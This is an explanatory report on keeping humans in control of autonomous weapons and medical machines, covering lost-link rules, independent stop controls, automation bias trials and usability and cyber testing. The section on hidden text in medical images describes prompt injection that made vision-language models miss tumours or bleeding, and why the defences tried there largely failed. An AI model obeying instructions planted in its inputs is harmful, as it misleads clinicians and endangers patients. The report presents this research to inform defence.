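The Department of Defense now requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" if they target objects, not people. The exemption makes military sense, but supervisors have the least time to intervene during these attacks.

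### What the machine does when the link fails

An operator who loses contact with a machine can no longer stop it, and the machine has to follow a rule that someone chose in advance. An attacker who can jam the link can trigger this rule at any time, so designers should treat it as a command the attacker can give.

| Behaviour on lost link | Where it makes sense | What an enemy can gain by jamming |
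|---|---|---|
| Hold position and wait | Short interruptions | The drone uses up its fuel in a predictable place |
| Return to base | A drone with enough fuel and a reliable position | The mission ends, and false position signals may lead the drone astray |
| Abort the attack | A weapon whose target may have moved or changed | The jammer protects the target |
| Continue | A ship's defences, or a pump running a dose that a nurse has confirmed | The operator loses her veto |

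A drone can combine these behaviours. It might hold for two minutes and then return, without starting an attack at any point. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it can't finish within the time and area its operators intended. Without a link, the weapon can't get that input, so it has to end the engagement.

Designers can also make the weapon continue only while it keeps receiving fresh, authenticated permission, rather than until it receives an order to stop. Jamming then stops the weapon instead of preventing operators from stopping it. The difficulty is choosing how long the weapon may continue without new permission.

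Suppose the station sends permission every 2 seconds and the weapon aborts after missing three messages in a row. The weapon will stop about 6 seconds after permission ends. But if the link loses 5% of messages at random, the chance of a needless abort during a one-hour mission is about 19%. Waiting for five missed messages cuts this chance to about 0.05%, but the weapon then takes about 10 seconds to stop, which is nearly the whole margin in the air-defence example. Real interference often blocks many messages in a row, so needless aborts would be more common than calculated here.

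### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a weapon's attack is usually safe because it leaves the target as it was, though there are exceptions, such as an attack that would have protected soldiers under fire. Switching off a weapon already in the air is not enough because it still has to come down somewhere. Its designers need to choose an empty area for it to land in or a way to disarm it.

Stopping a ventilator, by contrast, may cause brain damage within minutes if the patient can't breathe unaided. When its control software fails, a better response is to sound an alarm and switch to a simple backup that delivers breaths at a preset rate, while staff fetch a hand-operated breathing bag. Similarly, a ship whose defences stop during a missile attack may be hit within seconds.

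When an infusion pump detects a fault, the safe response depends on the drug. Stopping a painkiller for ten minutes causes discomfort, but ten minutes without a drug that maintains blood pressure can kill a patient. The pump's drug library could therefore specify, for each drug, whether to stop, continue at the last confirmed rate or drop to a low rate. Continuing is safe only if the fault has not affected the rate.

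These differences should also determine how easy a machine is to stop. Anyone supervising an attacking drone should be able to stop it with one action. Stopping a ventilator should require someone to confirm the command at the bedside, because a mistaken or malicious stop could do more harm than a short delay.

An attacker can exploit a surgical robot's safety stop. In 2015 Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington published tests on the Raven II, a research robot that a surgeon operates from a distance. They interfered with the connection while people used the robot to move small objects. Delayed and lost commands made its movements jerky and the task harder. The researchers could also trigger the robot's automatic safety stop repeatedly, preventing the operator from using it. Each stop worked as designed, but during an operation the repeated interruptions could have endangered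 a patient.

Bonaci's team recommended encrypting and authenticating the connection. This would block forged commands but would not help if the link failed, so a surgical team also needs someone in the room who can take over by hand. When the robot stops, its arms should hold still without pressing on tissue, and staff should be able to withdraw the instruments.

A secure connection also can't help if the robot's own computer is compromised. In 2016 Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues studied malicious software on a Raven II surgical robot that changed commands after the robot's safety software had checked them. Their defence used a model of the arm's physics to predict where each command would move it and blocked dangerous commands before the arm carried them out.

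### A stop control the software can't block

A stop button that only sends a request to the program running the machine will fail if that program freezes or someone has corrupted it. An independent stop needs its own route from the button to the hardware it stops. On a remotely operated gun, this could be a separate button with its own battery and radio, connected to a switch that cuts power to the firing circuit. The targeting computer should have no way to turn that power back on.

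The switch can be designed to stay closed only while it receives current. If the battery dies or someone cuts the wire, the switch opens and the gun can't fire. Such a switch would be deadly on a ventilator, where the independent circuit should start the backup instead.

Releasing the stop must not restart the action. Factory machines follow this rule, so pulling out the emergency stop button only allows a worker to press "start". According to Hawley, releasing the stop on Patriot's launchers in 2003 did restart the action. After someone releases a weapon's stop, the weapon should return to a mode that requires new approval, and the screen should show that mode in large letters beside the control.

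The operator also needs to know that the stop worked. As with any command, a reading from a separate sensor is better evidence than a message from the supervised software, and the sensor can light a lamp that the software doesn't control.

People rarely use these controls, so a broken one can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a stop control has a 1% chance of breaking in any year. If staff test it once a year, it will be out of order about 0.5% of the time, because a fault lasts an average of six months before the next test. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.04%. The test has to include the physical switch, since a lit lamp on the button shows only that the button works.

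Even an independent stop can't shorten the time an operator takes to notice and understand a problem. Cowen and Williams recommend that automation alert its supervisor when it is compensating for a fault. Their example is an unmanned boat that raises its engine power to hold its position when seaweed is caught around the propeller. If the software doesn't show the increase, the operator learns of the problem only when the engine reaches its limit. An early warning lets her start working on the problem while the engine still has power in reserve.

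### Who else can stop it

An operator may be unconscious, deceived or out of contact, so giving other people a stop control too can make sense. A second officer could stop a drone, and a nurse at the bedside could stop a pump that staff control from a central station. However, each additional person with a stop control may misuse it or have it stolen.

Suppose each person who holds a stop control is available 90% of the time and has a 1% chance per year of misusing it or having it stolen. If these events are independent, three holders give a 99.9% chance that someone can stop the machine, with about a 3% yearly risk of misuse or theft. Ten holders add almost nothing to availability but raise that risk to nearly 10%. This may still be acceptable for an attacking drone, because a false stop usually does little damage. It is too high for a ship's missile defences, so their stop control should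 work only from on board.

A manufacturer may also be able to stop its products remotely, either by sending a command or by shutting down servers the products need to run. This can save lives if the company finds a fault that makes thousands of pumps deliver too much of a drug. But anyone who steals the company's key could stop every pump at once, including those keeping patients alive. The company might also use its control in a payment dispute, or obey a government that wants to disable another country's weapons. If the company goes bankrupt, its servers may shut down and stop the products that depend on them, even if no one intends harm.

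Buyers should therefore ask what a product does when it can't reach its manufacturer, and disconnect the product to test the answer. A hospital could accept a remote command that prevents a pump from starting new infusions but leaves current ones running until a nurse has checked each patient. Stopping many devices at once could require approval from both the manufacturer and the hospital. An army at war has more reason to refuse any stop control outside its own chain of command, although it then gives up the manufacturer's help in an emergency.

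An attacker who triggers repeated false stops, even brief ones, may lead staff to tape over the stop button or bypass its circuit, leaving them without the control when they need it. A log of who stopped the machine, and from where, helps staff find the cause before they disable the control. On machines that are dangerous to stop, someone physically present should also be able to cancel a remote stop and block further ones.

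## When the operator is misled into approving

An approval should mean that a person checked an action and judged it right. Even an authenticated approval is worthless if that person never had a fair chance to refuse.

An operator can be misled even when all the sensor data are true. Suppose a drone films a man carrying a shovel, and a recognition program mistakes the shovel for a rifle in 10 of 200 frames. The program recommends a strike and shows the operator the three frames in which the shovel looks most like a rifle. Each picture is genuine, recent and correctly signed, but she never sees the 190 frames in which the shovel is obvious. No attacker is needed, because any program that chooses evidence by how well it supports the recommendation will mislead her.

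### How many wrong recommendations get through

A simple formula separates the program's errors from the reviewer's:

wrong actions = rate of wrong recommendations × share of them that the reviewer accepts

In a hypothetical hospital, a program recommends drug doses and a pharmacist reviews them. The program is wrong in 2% of cases, and the pharmacist accepts 30% of the wrong recommendations, so 0.6% of patients get a wrong dose. An attacker then causes half of the recommendations for a few chosen patients to be wrong. The pharmacist still accepts 30% of the wrong recommendations, so the rate of wrong doses among these patients is 15%, which is 25 times as high as before.

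| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Share accepted | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Attack on chosen cases | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| The same attack with more believable errors | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| The same attack on a reviewer who is twice as careful | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |

The hospital's statistics would barely change. If the attacker chooses 10 patients out of 10,000, the expected number of wrong doses rises from 60 to about 61. A good average is therefore weak evidence about the cases an attacker would pick. The third row matters too, because an attacker can choose plausible errors, while a program's accidental errors are sometimes absurd enough for anyone to catch.

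### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The 30% in the example is invented, but researchers have measured how people respond to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and were shown a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

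*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions wrong. Each radiologist saw both right and wrong suggestions, so differences between readers can't explain the drop in accuracy. But the experiment is a poor guide to error rates in practice, because no hospital would keep a product that was wrong 12 times in 40. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, also notes that the researchers did not compare these results with how radiologists read mammograms without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms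 may have been hard to rate anyway.

The order of the suggestions is the most worrying part for security, because an attacker could reproduce it by leaving a program accurate for months and changing its output only when a particular patient arrives.

Wrong advice may also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, the share of cancers the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked at these cases less often and more briefly, so they may have had less chance to notice a reason to doubt the AI.

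### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

A trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically would still be misled by faulty recommendations. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

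Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment, and 18 points for naming the right diagnosis first. These averages cover all six cases, so if the flawed set lowered scores only in the three cases where it contained errors, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

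The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have done better alone. It also doesn't show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it. Errors in half the cases are unrealistic for ordinary use, but they match the targeted attack in the pharmacist example.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. But they may have ignored it, and the comparison did not test how they would respond to deliberately wrong advice.

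### Explanations that make an error convincing

Designers often add explanations to AI recommendations so that people can spot bad ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan in which explanations gave clinicians little protection against a biased model. The clinicians assessed written patient cases, and systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Adding explanations reduced the loss only to about nine points. With an ordinary model, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by more than four points, so the explanations may have been useful when the model was right.

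Novices seem especially vulnerable. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided 111 medical students into groups that received correct explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses worse, while correct ones did not significantly improve them. The students' confidence was also no indication of whether their answers were right. They got only about a fifth of the questions right without any explanation, so they had little knowledge with which to judge the advice.

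*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, reports that practising physicians' accuracy held steady when they were given wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation, while other participants' accuracy fell by about 21%. This seems to conflict with the Pakistani trial, but the two studies used different cases and different doctors, and Columbia's physicians may have known enough about their cases to see through the explanation. It would be too strong to conclude that experts are immune, given how the most experienced radiologists did on mammograms.

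Showing more of a model's reasoning doesn't clearly help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer often failed to improve their diagnosis, and seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimate is too imprecise to show the effect's size.

Because an explanation from the program that made the recommendation is not independent evidence, it helps only if it points to something the reviewer can check for herself. A radiologist can look for an "irregular edge, upper left," but a drone operator has nothing to test if the explanation is "pattern consistent with a hostile convoy." *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify.

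### Volunteers and cadets identifying aircraft

Military evidence is thinner. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Each participant gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

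Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most, so a little knowledge of AI seems to make people more likely to follow its advice than no knowledge does.

These figures count every change, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice rather than errors. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses almost nothing by taking advice. We can therefore learn something from the experiment about public attitudes to AI, but little about how a trained radar operator would behave.

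In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI.

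The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). That is sensible if the description is true, but a supplier who exaggerates the testing, or an attacker who changes the label, could get more wrong recommendations accepted.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' better results, but they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets had scored 77% during practice, compared with the public's 52%. The public survey was also three years older, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Above all, cadets are not serving officers, and a picture quiz involves none of the fatigue or danger that a Patriot crew faces. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with non-commissioned officers and with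 officers later in their careers.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would be a serious fault in the opposite direction. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which people's first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change. For the public, it is based on 1,592 rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

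### Too many alarms and too little time

An attacker can also wear the reviewer down with false alarms. Suppose a monitor sounds an alarm for 95% of real emergencies and 5% of harmless readings, and one reading in 100 is an emergency. Then 10,000 readings produce 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so an alarm has a 16% chance of being real. An attacker who triples the false alarms cuts that chance to 6% without affecting the true ones. At two minutes per alarm, checking them all takes staff about 53 hours instead of 20. They will have to skip some, and it is reasonable for a nurse to skip the ones that look routine.

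Recommendations can pile up in the same way. Kahn and colleagues write that in the war with Iran, American commanders reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, to get information in minutes that once took hours or days. The program's speed doesn't make a human check any faster. If 40 recommendations arrive each hour and a proper check takes three minutes, one reviewer can check only 20 of them. Even if she catches 90% of the errors in those, she approves the other 20 blind. The share of wrong recommendations accepted is then:

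0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55%

With time to check everything, it would be 10%. The log would show 40 valid approvals in either case.

The aircraft experiment gives some evidence for the effect of pressure. In the harder rounds, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. But these rounds hid more of the aircraft and, in some cases, also allowed less time, so the result can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

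### Hidden text in medical images

In the pharmacist example, the attacker raised the rate of wrong recommendations. An attacker can do this without changing the program by tampering with its input. For example, a vision-language model, an AI program that takes in pictures and text and answers in words, can treat words inside a picture as instructions, even if a person looking at the picture would not notice them.

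*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision language models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. Without interference, the models missed between 17% and 41% of the tumours. With instructions inserted, some in the image and some in the accompanying text, they missed between 57% and 92%. These were general-purpose models, not approved medical products, and their ordinary error rates were already too high for diagnosis. Still, the experiment shows that someone who can alter an image before it reaches the model may change the diagnosis without access to the model.

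Three defences failed on three of the four models tested: telling the model to answer ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first, and combining the two. For the fourth model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%, which is still far too high for a hospital. The second copy probably added little because it looked at the same altered image.

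Later models had the same weakness. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 clips of surgical video. When misleading text stayed on the screen throughout, the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 50%, although its answers sometimes included a warning that the text did not match the video. The text could make models miss bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. On ten bleeding clips, asking the models to reason step by step raised one model's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered another's from 50% to 37%.

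In *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2025) taught medical models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with insurance fraud, by showing them examples. But a model that refuses such requests may still obey a hidden instruction to call a tumour healthy.

Signing each image at the scanner would expose text that someone added later. Clusmann and colleagues also recommend that human experts double-check critical decisions. If a doctor reads the model's report first, hidden text can mislead her through that report, although it can't mislead her directly.

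### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking the reviewer to **judge before seeing the recommendation** gives her an answer of her own to compare it with. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who made their own diagnosis first scored 82%, which is no meaningful difference. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%. The trial measured overall accuracy, not resistance to planted errors, so it is weak evidence of whether the order protects against attack. The aircraft experiments did use wrong advice, but every participant answered before seeing it, so they can't show whether the order helped. The remedy is still worth using for rare, irreversible decisions. A record of the reviewer's first answer also lets investigators see whether the machine changed her mind.

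**Showing contrary evidence** has better support, at least as a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had deliberate errors in the advice. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in tests and a traffic light based on ratings from three models from other companies or model families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

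The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The errors were also in ChatGPT's advice, not in the patient's file. If an attacker changed a laboratory result that all four models relied on, the models could agree on the wrong diagnosis and the light would be green. The drone operator would benefit more from seeing the frame that best contradicts the word "rifle", plus a few frames picked at random, but none of these trials tested that.

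**Planted test cases** are deliberate errors that a supervisor mixes into the work to see whether the reviewer catches them, and they might also keep the reviewer alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people accept more errors from automation that is constantly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. The trials with radiologists and doctors used planted errors to measure over-reliance, so they show that the method can detect over-reliance but not that it reduces it.

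A hospital would need time to plant enough errors to measure a reviewer's performance precisely. If a reviewer accepts 6 of 20 planted errors, her true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. With 100 planted errors, the margin of error shrinks to about nine points either way. The system must also withdraw each planted case before anyone acts on it. For weapons, the tests should be run in a simulator, because a false strike recommendation on a live system could kill someone if the withdrawal failed.

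**Workload limits** make sense given the arithmetic of the 40 recommendations, though direct evidence for them is weak. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. That works for accidental errors, but an attacker would plant errors in the cases reviewers skip, so reviewers should also check some cases at random. Grading tests is very different from approving strikes, and the workshops did not measure how many errors a limit would prevent. If cases can wait, a system can enforce a limit by holding back new recommendations until the reviewer has dealt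 with the old ones.

A second reader, or a second person approving a command, helps to the extent that they work independently. In the attacked cases, if each reviewer independently accepts 30% of wrong recommendations, adding a second reviewer would cut wrong actions from 15% to 4.5%. If the second reviewer defers to the first and accepts 80% of the errors that reach them, the rate falls only to 12%. The 4.5% figure is optimistic because an error that convinces one expert will often convince another.

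### People also make mistakes without a machine

A fair assessment of a person using a machine must allow for the mistakes people make on their own. The crew of the USS Vincennes erred partly by rejecting correct data from their own system. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, a medical language model, contained clinically significant invented details. Cardiologists supervising the model usually noticed these details, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. However, many of the inventions were mild, and no attacker had tried to make them believable.

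Supervision by a doctor may sometimes lower accuracy, because clinicians can be poor judges of when to trust a model, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of a medical journal article. Each time someone wrongly overrules an accurate program, it becomes less useful.

The pharmacist example can include these errors. Assume that she gets 8% of doses wrong when she works alone. With the program, she accepts 30% of its wrong recommendations and wrongly rejects 3% of its correct ones. If she otherwise chooses the right dose, her total error rate is:

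2% × 30% + 98% × 3% = about 3.5%

The program more than halves her errors, so removing it for fear of automation bias would harm patients. In the attacked cases, where half the recommendations are wrong, her calculated error rate is 16.5%, about twice her rate without the program. Her error rate is the same with or without the program when about 19% of its recommendations are wrong.

When a check suggests that someone has tampered with the inputs, the program should withhold its recommendation instead of adding a warning to it, because the reviewer may do better without it. This works only if she still has enough practice at judging cases alone and enough time to do so.

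## Testing the interface with real users and real attackers

The experiments with radiologists, doctors and cadets measured how people generally respond to wrong advice. The maker of a particular pump or weapon also has to find out how people behave with that product, preferably before it is used where lives are at risk. Usability testers do this by watching ordinary users make mistakes, and security testers do it by trying to break in.

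### Watching nurses use a pump

IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for making medical devices usable. Emergo by UL (2023), a consultancy, describes it as a general blueprint that European and British regulators accept, and the Johner Institute, another consultancy, lists it among the standards that American regulators recognise. The FDA, the American regulator, sets out its own similar method in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). For an infusion pump, the method has six steps.

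1. The maker lists the *critical tasks*, meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or leaves them out. Entering the rate is one. The FDA advises choosing these tasks by how bad the harm would be, because nobody can estimate how likely most mistakes are before watching people use the device.
2. Small groups try early versions and say aloud what they are thinking. Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give five to eight people per type of user as the usual size.
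3. Designers remove the hazards they have found. The best repair makes the mistake impossible. The next best is a safeguard such as an interlock or an alert. Warnings in the manual and extra training come last, because people forget training and may not have the manual at hand.
4. At least 15 people from each distinct group of users try the finished pump on a manikin, with dim light, other alarms or interruptions if real users would face them. Nobody helps them or asks them to think aloud. They get only the training that real users would get, and then a break of an hour or even several days, so that some of it fades.
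5. Observers record every error and near miss on a critical task, and afterwards ask the participants what happened.
6. The maker traces each dangerous error to the part of the interface that caused it, changes that part and tests again.

The FDA illustrates the last two steps with a hypothetical example. Three participants start to flush a pump's tubing while it is still connected to the patient. Two others avoid the mistake but say in interviews that the same screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the error or reports confusion.

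Test participants must resemble the device's intended users. The manufacturer's employees normally can't take part, and the FDA generally wants participants who live in the United States, partly because other countries use different units. In one FDA example, users enter a patient's weight in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms. For a 70-kilogram patient they would enter 154, and a pump that calculated the dose from that number would deliver 2.2 times the intended dose.

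The FDA sets no pass mark for these tests. According to the National Academies slides, manufacturers used to set their own targets, such as 90% of new users programming a pump in under five minutes, and claimed success without explaining the failures. If 14 of 15 nurses enter the right rate and the other enters a rate ten times too high, the 93% success rate would beat a 90% target, but the FDA wants to know why the one nurse failed. It also won't accept a promise of more training or a clearer manual unless the manufacturer has tested the change and shown that it works.

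Some errors still remain. In one FDA example, a few participants skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood test. They have read the warning and know the risk, but say "that's just not how I do it". Changing the screen probably wouldn't help, and the FDA would accept the remaining risk because the benefit of the test outweighs it.

Device makers have not always known when they had to submit such tests. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, writes that the requirement was especially unclear for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, where a maker shows that its product is equivalent to one already on sale. In May 2026 the FDA replaced a 2022 draft with final guidance, which it describes as a risk-based framework for deciding what human factors information makers should include in a submission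 (FDA, 2026).

### What 15 people can and can't show

Suppose a fault in the interface trips up each user with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* participants avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the problem at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing it with 15 people | With 30 people | With 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
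| 10% | 79% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 54% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 3% | 26% |

Fifteen people are therefore enough to find most common problems, but they will usually miss one that affects a user in 100.

The FDA bases its minimum on an experiment by Faulkner (2003), in which 60 people tried a piece of software. When she drew random groups of 15 from the 60, they found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. Groups of five found 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%. These figures look better than those in the table because the known problems were only the ones found by the same 60 people. A problem that affects one user in 1,000 had only a 6% chance of turning up among them, and if it didn't, it wasn't counted as missed.

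The FDA warns against relying on the formula, which assumes that every user is equally likely to meet a given problem. Suppose half of users over 70 misread a screen and all younger users read it correctly. A test with two people over 70 has a 75% chance of revealing the fault, but a test with only younger people can't reveal it, however many take part. The agency therefore wants at least 15 people from each distinct group, and sometimes more.

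By the same arithmetic, a small test with no errors proves little. If none of 15 people makes a certain error, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%, because at that rate 15 people in a row would avoid the error 5% of the time. (This is the usual 95% bound, found by solving (1 − *p*)^15 = 0.05.) To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 trials with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error.

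No maker will run thousands of sessions with nurses for every screen, but a tester can often make a rare error common by recreating the conditions that cause it. Suppose nurses enter the wrong dose only when an alarm interrupts them halfway through typing, which happens in one session out of 50, and half of the interrupted nurses make the mistake. The error rate in ordinary use is then 1%, and a test with 15 nurses under those conditions has a 14% chance of catching it. If the tester interrupts every nurse at that moment, the error rate rises to 50% and the chance of missing the fault falls to about one in 33,000. This works only if the tester thinks of the interruption beforehand. The FDA therefore asks makers to include rare but dangerous situations in their tests, though it admits that these are hard to identify.

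### Why clean trials don't bound an attacker

These calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of later use, which is no longer true when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a pump's screen shows the wrong dose after one unusual sequence of network messages, which occurs by chance once in a million infusions. Testers who run 2,995 trials have a 0.3% chance of seeing it. An attacker who has discovered the sequence can send it to every pump in the hospital, and for those patients the failure rate is close to 100%. The bound of one in 1,000 from well-run trials is still correct for accidents, but it doesn't cover attacks.

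Usability testing also deliberately excludes most attacks. The FDA classes sabotage as "abnormal use" if interface design could not reasonably control it, and separates it from the errors that manufacturers must look for. This limit is sensible for a usability test, since no screen layout can stop a determined saboteur, but it means a device can pass without anyone having tried to deceive its users.

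Adversarial testers start from a goal, such as changing the dose without the nurse noticing, and look for any way to achieve it. Readers need to know the test conditions to interpret the result. "Four experienced testers with access to the hospital network failed to change the dose in two weeks" is more useful to a buyer than "the pump is secure", which tells them nothing useful. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas.

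When two teams test an interface separately, the overlap between their findings can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10. If they have eight flaws in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15, and since the teams have found 14 between them, about one remains. If they have only four in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30, and since they have found 18, about 12 remain. These estimates are usually too low, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is hard for the other too. They are still more informative than the number of flaws found, which differs only slightly between the two cases.

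### Developmental, operational and cyber tests

The US military instead divides its tests into *developmental* and *operational*. In developmental tests, which roughly correspond to verification, engineers run the weapon under controlled conditions with measuring instruments attached, to see whether it meets its technical requirements and, if not, why. In operational tests, which roughly correspond to validation, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange.

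For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense also requires repeated cyber tests and a search for unexpected behaviour. Cyber testers usually begin by looking for weaknesses with the developers' help. Later they simulate enemy attacks while operators try to do their jobs. This second stage matters most for an oversight interface, because it shows whether the operators notice that something is wrong.

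Testing has to continue after a weapon enters service. Signed updates keep out unauthorized software, but an authorized update can still break a safety feature, so the department requires new tests after changes. It pays particular attention to new operating states, such as "standby" or "armed", and to the transitions between states. A weapon with five states has 20 possible transitions (5 × 4), and a sixth state brings the number to 30. Testers who checked only that the new state worked would miss the ten new transitions, one of which might go from standby straight to firing. Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown describes a control that did this, which the Army had improvised during the war.

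The department also wants to know when the weapon's surroundings change. If an enemy learns to imitate a friendly signal, an old test result may no longer apply even though the weapon itself has not changed.

### What the testers found

In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a review of the Pentagon's tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined, often with simple tools. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

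Several of these tests involved the oversight interface directly. One team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens live and manipulate the system. Another displayed a message on the users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. The message was an obvious joke, but a team with the same access could have changed a label or a position instead.

The operators' reactions were at least as worrying. In one test, an intrusion alarm detected the attackers, but the operators did nothing because the alarm was always red. A purely technical test would have recorded the alarm as a success. In another test, the testers rebooted a system, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

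Weapon programs did not always fix the flaws that testers found. One program had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Some program officials told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed test results as unrealistic. GAO thought the tests had probably understated the problem, because the testers had limited time and did not use every method available to a hostile state.

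These findings are too old to show how secure a weapon is in 2026. GAO did not name the systems, and the Pentagon has since tightened its rules, though progress has been uneven. In 2021 GAO examined five weapon programs and found that three had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Without those requirements, a supplier can hardly be held to a security test. This year, GAO noted that an Army evaluation of the NGC2 command system had put off dealing with the system's vulnerabilities.

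In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks such tests, by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended the office's contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The tests did not stop, because the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own testers.

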